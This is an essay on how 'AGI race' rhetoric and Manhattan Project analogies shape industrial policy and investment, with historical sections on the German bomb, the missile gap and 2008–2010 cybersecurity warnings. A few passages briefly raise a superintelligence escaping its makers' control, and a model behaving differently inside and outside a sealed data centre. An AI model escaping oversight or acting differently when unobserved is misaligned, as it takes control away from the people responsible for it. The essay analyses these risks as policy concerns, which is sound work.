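# The "AGI race" and the Manhattan Project analogy: how talk of a race shapes industrial policy and market expectations

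## What it means to call AI development a race

The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in artificial intelligence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page begins with almost the same words. Senior figures in both American parties talk this way, and so do the heads of AI companies and their investors. Some of them also compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

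Race framing describes AI development as a contest with a finish line, a winner and losers. It matters in practice because people give the race as their reason for acting. Officials use it to justify industrial policy, which is government action to build up particular industries through money, permits, purchases, trade rules or exemptions. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), records technology lobbyists using it to argue against regulation. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without talk of a race, and the answer depends partly on which race the speaker means.

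### A goal without an agreed test

The most commonly mentioned finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, the next step, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent humans. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, by the science journalist Musser, separates two qualities that this usage confuses, how general a system is and how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first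 large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. On that reasoning, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the first researchers to adopt the term, thinks today's systems still need far too much data and computing power to deserve it. Politicians have since used these terms even more loosely. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

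With no test for AGI, two technology executives could announce its arrival that same month. On 3 September OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing", then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The columnist Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this exchange as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot pointed out his commercial interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

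AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man named a definition or a threshold, and compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The results were very strong but could not settle whether AGI had been reached. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The organisers caution that a saturated score does not prove AGI.

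OpenAI and Microsoft, which had a great deal of money at stake, tried to define when AGI would be reached. From 2019 their partnership gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI, so they needed a way to tell when it had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces their attempts. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies assigned the decision to an independent panel of experts. In April 2026 they gave up trying to determine when AGI had arrived, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

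Governments that speak of winning have no definition of it even as specific as the $100 billion figure. If Brockman and Huang were right, an American company had reached AGI by early September 2026, yet in the middle of that month Trump was still proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). If nobody can tell when the goal has been reached, it can justify further effort indefinitely, and each speaker can define it to suit themselves. Hanna and Bender's main complaint in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) is that definitions of AGI tend to fit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. The Microsoft contract supports this. Their further claim, that the term refers to no particular imminent technology, looks weaker given what models could do a year later.

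### Four contests under one name

A race ordinarily has a goal that every runner knows, a moment when it ends, and a winner whose position at that moment matters more than what happens afterwards. The race to the Moon fits this description. Arbel and Tokson agree, but they deny that AI development has any such end point. People who want an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project disagree with them. People use the word "race" for at least four kinds of competition, which fit the description to very different degrees.

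The contest to build AGI first comes closest to being a race. It has a goal, though a vaguely defined one, and an account of why finishing first would matter. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* summarises the view that has taken hold in Washington, which is that whoever first reaches something resembling AGI wins because they will use it for strategic gain.

In a military arms race, by contrast, states build up weapons against one another, each trying not to fall behind, until the race ends in war, exhaustion or agreement, if it ends at all. Writing in Time in 2023, the researcher Katja Grace described the classic trap, in which both sides spend, neither gains a relative advantage, and neither dares to stop. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI complicates matters because its capabilities, unlike planes and missiles, can't simply be counted and are hard to measure even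 for the people who build them. Two governments looking at the same evidence may therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

Companies also compete with each other for customers, staff and capital, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats this corporate race separately from the military one. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) accepts that firms have a first-mover advantage but doubts that states do. Even for firms, the advantage may not last. Arbel and Tokson observe that AI products show few network effects, which make a service such as a social network more valuable as more people join, and that the leading laboratories swap places on performance rankings from month to month. They concede that there are good arguments on both sides about whether a lasting lead will emerge.

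Finally, countries compete over diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through an economy, as distinct from its invention. Much of the Action Plan's opening is about this. It says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. That is a competition for market share and adoption, and it has no fixed end. Holland Michel adds that a state can have more AI than its rivals and still gain no net strategic advantage if the systems perform poorly in critical functions. That judgment was based on the technology of early 2023, and the systems have improved enormously since, but having AI is still different from benefiting from it.

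Evidence about one contest can mislead when people apply it to another. A Chinese lead in factory automation would be evidence about diffusion, but very weak evidence about whether China is trying to build AGI first. A monthly change at the top of a performance table is commercial news. Speakers often switch between these meanings of "race", usually towards the contest to reach AGI, which is the most dramatic because it alone seems likely to have a lasting winner.

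### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea behind that promise is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes this definition. Advocates of racing seldom use the phrase. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", which falls well short of world domination but might still be worth having.

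A lead of a few months has to grow to become decisive. The usual explanation of how it could is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, the improved AI does that work better still, and progress feeds on itself through better software, better chips and more factories to make them. The size of the lead depends heavily on how capability grows. Suppose one country starts this process six months before another. If capability doubles every month, the leader stays 64 times ahead for as long as both keep doubling. If it instead rises by the same amount each month, the leader is twice as far along a year after it starts, but only about 11% ahead after five years.

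AI researchers have not ruled out the steep curve. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Arbel and Tokson expect the flatter curve. They note that each equal gain in a model's performance has so far required multiplying the computing power used, and they expect the bottleneck to become electricity and industrial capacity, areas where China may be stronger.

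The lead must also give its holder power over a rival with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues review fears that AI could neutralise the rival's deterrent by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a leak-proof missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Arbel and Tokson argue that a permanent military win would require conquering the other country, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission, and politicians who promise victory rarely say which of these they intend.

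By contrast, *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, with computing power and talent concentrated enough for the lead to matter. The disagreement is about whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks over time. Rendall and colleagues add that the first superintelligence might escape its makers' control, in which case the machine would hold the decisive advantage and the country that built it would lose along with everyone else.

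### How talk can have effects

Talk of a race might simply describe events. Scholars have identified several ways in which it could also change them.

One is securitization, the international relations term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. A speaker with authority names the threat, an audience accepts it, and a measure goes through that ordinary procedure would have slowed or stopped. The threat may be real. A speaker can securitize an issue without threat inflation, which is stating a danger more strongly than the evidence supports, and can inflate a threat without securitizing it. Arbel and Tokson do not use the word securitization, but they describe its result when they complain that the race suspends the weighing of costs and benefits that regulators apply to drugs, cars and coal plants. One of their examples is Pete Hegseth,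 the defence secretary, who ordered AI into a range of military systems on the ground that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour departs from what people want.

Promises influence investors and partners in another way, which researchers study in the sociology of expectations. A company promises AGI. Backers who believe it commit money, suppliers plan around it, and their commitments make the promise look more credible to the next round of backers, who fear missing out. By then the company cannot quietly drop the goal, because its funding and its partners' plans all assume it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this tradition to AGI and argues that vagueness helps sustain the cycle. A broad promise attracts many kinds of supporter and can be revised when it disappoints, whereas a narrowly defined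 product such as a type of insulin either works or fails. The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by AGI's promoters, so it explains how the cycle could work but does not measure how much money it moved. It also treats AGI as lacking technical feasibility, which was doubtful in 2025 and is harder to defend now. The mechanism does not require a false promise, though, because a company that is delivering on its promise is just as bound by it.

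A race between states can be understood as a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Each state then takes the other's investment as further evidence that they are competing. Arbel and Tokson think race talk can start this cycle by itself, and call it a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

Whether talk of a race can start one depends on how the two states rank the possible outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before criticizing it. Each state most prefers to race while the other holds back, followed by both holding back, then both racing, and finally holding back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. But a state might prefer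 shared restraint to racing alone if it fears what a hastily built system would do, since, as Grace writes in her article, the winner "may be advanced AI itself". If both states have that preference, racing makes sense for each only if the other is racing. A speech about Chinese progress can then tip both into a race that neither wanted, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing because Washington would race regardless.

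Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised this worry early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Writing in late 2017, the two Cambridge researchers examined the risks of an AI race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The dangers they considered included cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talent and that China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. But a race narrative could do damage of its own, so they asked how AI researchers should respond to it and looked for other ways to describe the work that would encourage collaboration. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, later warned that the perception of a race would prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems, and that this was a greater danger than falling behind.

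One objection to this warning is that keeping quiet also carries risks if a rival really is close to a dangerous capability. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that disagree over whether the main danger is the competitive rush or the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody is sure who has what. In that debate, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. The harm that race talk does therefore depends on what the rival was doing and on what people did because of the talk.

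### Four questions for each case

An analysis of any episode should first establish whether the claim about the rival was true, judged both by what the speaker could have known then and by what came out later. It should check the particular contest the speaker described, because a rival may be spending heavily on AI without trying to reach AGI first.

Readers can ask who gained from the claim that AI development is a race, whether through contracts, budgets, votes, share prices or exemptions from rules. If someone gained, that is a reason to examine the claim more closely, but not to reject it. Huang, for example, profits when people believe in AGI, and would profit just as much if they were right.

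The next question is what was decided or bought. Laws, export rules and signed chip orders leave a record, whereas a speech may lead to nothing. Announced investments need particular care because a company can announce one long before it spends the money.

The hardest question is whether a decision would have been the same without talk of a race. A plan made before the alarm about a rival probably did not depend on it, and a company with paying customers waiting for its product has a reason to build data centres whatever China does. But if officials had refused a measure for years and then adopted it within weeks of a warning about a rival, with little else changed, the warning very likely mattered. Often the evidence shows at most that talk of a race determined the timing, size or legal form of a decision that was coming anyway.

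## The wartime bomb project, the missile gap and the later uses of the analogy

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany, which was making little effort to build a bomb. The German army withdrew from nuclear research in early 1942, just as the Americans were preparing to build a bomb in earnest, and the Allies were not certain that Germany had no bomb until their own was nearly finished. Fifteen years later the United States hurried to close a Soviet missile lead, but the lead turned out not to exist. In both cases the government committed enormous sums before it knew what its rival was doing.

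### The race against Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis quickly saw what it might lead to, and one of them, Leo Szilárd, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939). Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" possible. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for faster experiments, from private donors if necessary. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, noting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Despite the letter's reputation, Einstein did not say that Germany was building a bomb or ask the United States to build one.

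The letter led to a small exploratory committee, which achieved little. The stronger push came from Britain. In March 1940, two refugee physicists there, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum explaining how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could work. British calculations based on the memorandum impressed American officials in 1941. Roosevelt approved an expanded programme that October, two months before Pearl Harbor, and the Army took over the work in 1942.

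American fear of a German bomb peaked at about the same time. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a June 1942 memo by Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, Compton wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about German work, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and might have started sooner. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, thinks the fear was genuine, but points out that it also served Compton, who wanted the American programme to move faster.

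The Germans had considered the same possibilities and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), the German army was ordered in December 1941, with the invasion of Russia in trouble, to drop research that would not produce results in time for the war. It handed its uranium project back to a civilian research council. By June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, had become convinced that an atomic bomb was futile, and he backed the V-2 rocket instead. Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 and perhaps 10 million on nuclear research.

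Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading authority on the subject, thinks they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that the bomb programme never started, because nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum that a government could have used to make a decision. Both sides accept that the Nazi state never mounted the industrial effort a bomb required. According to a review by Reed (2025), *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, Walker's core argument is that the German project mattered because fear of it spurred the Allies on.

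### Why the work continued

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, was too easy to keep track of, and there was no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Published research also suggested this. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by physicists a bomb project could not have spared. Peierls had read the early ones for the British and found them reassuring. The Americans probably never studied them systematically.

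General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not accept the British conclusion as final. In January 1944 he wrote that as long as there were definite possibilities that it was wrong, the Allies could not afford to rely on it. His position had some logic, because failing to find a bomb project does not prove that none exists. It was also convenient, because, as Wellerstein observes, the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything.

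Other officials were already changing their language. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Hitler was to a bomb. In Strasbourg, in November 1944, they captured papers that the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, though he was less sure at the time (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Groves appears to have remained unconvinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and their staff.

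Only one scientist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, left because of this news. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team there, had joined to deter Hitler. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that Groves had told him over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat saw no reason to stay, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers made him promise not to tell his colleagues why.

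Rotblat had already talked to many of them about it, and he asked others later. They most often said they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project tested a bomb in July, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains the project's start and speed much better than its completion. By 1944 the United States had built the factories and spent most of the money, and it was still fighting a war in which the bomb might be useful.

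### A project with an end

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Congressional Research Service prepared this comparison during a debate on energy policy. At its peak the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Its workforce reached 125,310 in mid-1944. Turnover was high, so the total number of workers was much larger. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about half a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, worked on it before the war ended.

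The Manhattan Project was mainly an effort to build and run factories. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 63% of spending up to the end of 1945, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state took 21%. Los Alamos, whose scientists people now associate with the project, accounted for about 4%. AI developers, who spend heavily on data centres and chips, resemble the project more closely in this respect than its popular image as a gathering of geniuses would suggest.

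The project also had a single product and a decisive way to test it. Martin and Halina stress in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had done most of the hard science before the project began. The remaining work was mainly engineering: separating enough uranium-235, manufacturing plutonium and making the plutonium explode properly. Everyone who saw the test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 knew that it had succeeded. The argument over whether GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI showed that there is no equivalent test for AGI.

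The government was the only customer, and it decided when the job was done. It did not need the bomb to be cheap, popular or competitive with rival products. Brookings puts the average cost of the first four devices at $5 billion each in 1996 prices, which would have ruined almost any commercial venture.

The Manhattan Project was also secret. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein describes secrecy as the policy that affected everything else. It kept Congress from asking questions while the cost grew to five times the $400 million that Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had guessed in 1942. It also concealed the change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to using an American one first. It did not keep out Soviet spies. Wellerstein finds modern public calls for another Manhattan Project odd, because nobody publicly called for the original and the security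 officers would have silenced anyone who did.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither report, which warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. The fear was that if the Soviets had enough missiles first, they might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. They could then attack, or get what they wanted by threatening to.

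Official forecasts supported the alarm. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959 with a crash effort, and thousands later in the decade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these forecasts by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, doubted the forecasts, but their dissent had little influence. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election, and it is still unclear how far he believed in it.

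By 1961 American spy satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to test the claim. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, later put the Soviet total at four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about 40, a gap of ten to one in its favour. Ellsberg found it even more disturbing that the Soviets had been able to build many more missiles since 1957 and had chosen not to, because this meant they could not have been planning the surprise attack that he and his colleagues had spent years trying to prevent.

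The American build-up continued after the discovery. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs, most of them ordered after officials knew that the gap was imaginary. As with the bomb, a mistaken belief about a rival helped to start a programme that continued after the mistake was discovered. By then the Air Force had a new kind of force to run, manufacturers had contracts, and officials could cite other reasons for having missiles, such as their ability to survive an attack in underground silos. The Soviets began a large build-up of their own in the mid-1960s. They might have done so anyway, but the American lead gave them a good reason.

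### Were both races mistakes?

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, used these two cases to warn people who work on AI safety. He argued that talented, well-meaning experts had twice wrongly convinced themselves that they were in a race for survival against a totalitarian enemy. The main effect of their work was to make dangerous weapons arrive sooner, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and about five years for the ICBM. He feared that AI experts would one day perceive an "AGI gap" and demand a similar sprint. He calculated that this would cost the United States about $84 billion a year if it took the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. He advised AI experts to make sure that the rival was really racing before they joined in, and to be wary of secrecy, which had helped both errors persist.

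Belfield can only guess how much time was lost. He reasons that without the scientists' lobbying, and outside a world war, no American government would have spent so much on an unproven weapon. This is plausible, but he overstates the influence of the 1939 letter when he describes it as advocating a Manhattan Project. The British evidence that a bomb would work probably mattered more, and it would have mattered to a country at war with Japan even if Germany had had no physicists.

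A common reply to his argument is that nobody could have ruled out a German bomb when the Americans made their decision. Belfield accepts this, and says the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. The reply has some support from calculations by Popp and colleagues, who find that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if an all-out effort had begun by about the middle of 1940. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb could justify a great deal of spending. The reply is a good defence of the 1942 decision but a poor one of continuing the project as before in 1944, when the evidence had changed.

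Others point out that a rival did build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. Belfield answers that it caught up so quickly because its spies had stolen so much from the Manhattan Project. This is a case of knowledge leakage, in which a leader's methods pass to rivals through publication, copying, hiring or theft. Stalin also ordered a full-scale effort only after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown him that the weapon worked. The American project therefore gave the Soviet Union both a motive to build a bomb and information that helped it do so faster. But Soviet physicists were capable of building one without stolen plans, and if the United States had held back, it might eventually have faced a Soviet monopoly. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but this did not bring it lasting dominance.

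Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. Before the Soviet test, one American estimate had given the Soviets a decade to build a bomb. Belfield mentions this, along with cases in which governments may have read a rival correctly, such as the battleship race before the First World War. His two false alarms show how a mistaken race can begin, but they can't show how often warnings of a race are false, because he chose them for being false.

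### A Manhattan Project for everything else

American politicians have long wanted to repeat the bomb project's success on other problems. In January 1971 President Nixon told Congress that "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and put a man on the Moon should go into conquering cancer. In November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, he invoked Apollo and the Manhattan Project again when he promised that the United States would be able to meet its own energy needs by the end of the decade. Neither effort produced a single decisive success like the bomb test in New Mexico. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, some of which doctors can now treat well, and the country was still importing large amounts of oil in 1980.

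Even so, Wellerstein found that the phrases "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" were rare in Google's collection of scanned books during the Cold War and became more common after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2013 he was seeing calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes that included AIDS, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements.

One of these calls reached a vote. In January 2009 a member of the House of Representatives introduced the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, a bill that offered cash prizes for progress towards seven technical goals, from cheap biofuel to a working fusion reactor. It also proposed a commission to plan for complete energy independence within 20 years. In June supporters tried to substitute it for the main climate and energy bill, but the House rejected the substitution by 256 votes to 172.

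Four days after that vote, the Congressional Research Service published its comparison of federal energy research since the 1970s with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Federal energy research, 1974–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average cost per year (2008 dollars) | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
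| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | A Moon landing and safe return | Varied energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection |
| Final customer | Government | Government | Private sector |

Energy research cost more in total than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but the government spread the spending over 35 years. That does not fully explain why people generally judged energy research less successful, because they did so even for its best-funded years, from 1975 to 1980, when it received about as much per year as Apollo. The differences in the last two rows of the table explain more. Energy research had several goals that could conflict, since the cheapest fuel may also be the dirtiest. A technology that performed well in the laboratory also failed if companies and households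 did not want to buy it.

Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large fuel projects that industry considered too risky. When oil prices fell, the fuels it supported became much less attractive, and it closed in 1986. The Manhattan Project did not depend on market demand in this way, so a fall in the price of conventional explosives would have made no difference to it. In 2010, American and British researchers made the same point about climate technology in the journal Research Policy. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports their argument that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes succeeded without needing firms and individuals to adopt a wide range of technologies.

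This is the biggest thing the analogy leaves out. It matters less for a government that wanted only to build one extremely capable AI system for its own use, because the government could act as the sole customer, as it did for the bomb. If the goal were to spread AI through the economy, the government would face the same difficulties as the energy planners, and a secret laboratory would be poorly suited to the task.

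### The analogy reaches AI

People were comparing AI to the Manhattan Project well before chatbots became popular. In 2019, Martin and Halina found the comparison in descriptions of DeepMind's attempt to build AGI and in a call for investment by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Ron Brachman, who had directed research on cognitive systems at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build a machine as competent as a three-year-old.

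Martin and Halina considered the comparison misleading. Besides the lack of a clear problem and an agreed test, they said that AI had no settled scientific principles and that no AI project had anything like the bomb's budget. They also argued that AI experts worked for competing companies and that AI inspired nothing like the urgency that Hitler had inspired. They suggested the electrical grid as a better model, because it grew piecemeal, mostly in private hands at first, and changed society gradually. Their point about money is now out of date, because the largest technology companies each spend more on AI in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, even after inflation. The lack of a theory of intelligence has also mattered less than they expected. But the experts still work for rival companies that have to serve customers.

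The best-known early proposal for an AI Manhattan Project was about safety, unlike most later ones. On 8 May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) in Politico. A week later he set out the details in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond admitted that "a Manhattan Project for X" was a cliché that seldom deserved its hype, but thought AI was the exception. He feared a superintelligence that its makers could not control, and one of his aims was to "forestall the present arms-race dynamic" among AI companies.

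Under his plan, the government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. They could carry on with ordinary products, but would need outside audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the most capable available. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. The project would also give independent scientists access to large models and provide computing power for the government's use.

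Hammond wanted the government to build AI models far larger than companies could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers could then study how such systems behaved years before they reached the market. He wanted to do this without slowing AI down, and estimated that it would cost several billion dollars. This part of the analogy holds up well. The government would have been the only customer, since companies had little reason to pay for experiments that would never become products.

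It is less clear how the people running such a project would have known when it was finished. A test can show whether a bomb works, but a model that behaves well in a sealed data centre might behave differently outside it. Hammond also accepted some risk that the project would create the superintelligence he feared, because he thought it was better to find out under controlled conditions. Other governments would have had to trust that an American programme to build the world's most powerful AI was meant for safety research. If they did not, the project could have started a race between states, even though it was designed to calm one between companies.

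Ten days after Hammond's essay appeared in Politico, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for a "San Francisco Project" that would bring leading researchers together to work out how to build safe AI before AGI arrived. Both writers wanted to prevent a technical failure that would threaten every country. In November 2024 a congressional commission used the analogy for a different goal, which Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes as reaching AGI before America's rivals.

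## Cybersecurity warnings, 2008 to 2015

Wellerstein's list of causes for which people wanted a new Manhattan Project included cybersecurity, and the cabinet secretary responsible for cybersecurity was among those who wanted one. Between 2008 and 2012, current and retired senior American officials warned that foreign hackers could do as much harm as the attack on Pearl Harbor or those of 11 September 2001. They described a contest with no finish line that the United States was already losing. As with AGI later, the public could not see what the rivals were capable of, and some of the people describing the danger also sold protection against it. Enough time has passed to compare the warnings with what happened.

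### Chertoff, McConnell and Panetta

Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, spoke on 8 April 2008 at the RSA conference, a security industry gathering in San Francisco. Three months earlier, President Bush had signed a classified directive on defending the government's networks. "I don't want to overdo the analogy," Chertoff (2008) said, but it would "almost be like a Manhattan project". Devost (2008), in *Flashback to 1997 with Cyber Manhattan Project*, quotes an unhedged news report that the government had launched a cybersecurity "Manhattan Project". Devost, who worked in the field, traced the phrase back to 1997 and found it hard to get excited about it again. Chertoff had used a version of it himself, according to the headline of Needle (2005), *DHS Chief Calls for Reverse Manhattan Project*.

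Much of the plan Chertoff described was routine. The government would cut the number of connections between its civilian networks and the internet from thousands to about 50. Every agency would have to monitor its systems around the clock, and EINSTEIN, a tool that looked for suspicious traffic, would cover all of them. Chertoff also hoped to detect attacks before anyone launched them, but one security executive told the Mail & Guardian that existing technology could detect a break-in only after it had happened (*Top US official pushes cybersecurity goals*, 2008).

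The Department of Homeland Security's *Fact Sheet* (2008) put the request for securing all federal computer systems at $7.2 billion for the following year, up from $6.6 billion. This 9% rise is too small to call a crash programme, but Chertoff said much of the work was secret, so the public figures may leave some of it out.

Mike McConnell made a much stronger claim two years later. He had been director of national intelligence until 2009, and was now an executive vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that depends heavily on government contracts. On 23 February 2010 he told a Senate committee that if the country went to war in cyberspace that day, it would lose. AFP's *US would lose cyberwar* (2010) reports that he compared the danger to the Soviet nuclear threat. Five days later he wrote in the Washington Post, "The United States is fighting a cyberwar today, and we are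 losing." Michigan Public (2010) quoted this alongside his successor as director, Dennis Blair, who had told Congress that month only that the country's defences "are not strong enough".

McConnell's evidence was mostly espionage against companies, including a recent break-in at Google's email service that investigators linked to China. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, the best-known critique of these warnings, object that stolen emails are little evidence that anyone could wreck the banking system or the power grid. McConnell also wanted to re-engineer the internet so that the authorities could trace who had done what. Stanley (2010), in *U.S. Security Agencies Begging for a Cybersecurity "Cold War"*, called this a bid for power by the security agencies and pointed out that Booz Allen stood to earn large sums from cybersecurity consulting. The warning still spread quickly,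 and in early April two senators quoted his line about losing at the start of an article supporting their own cybersecurity bill.

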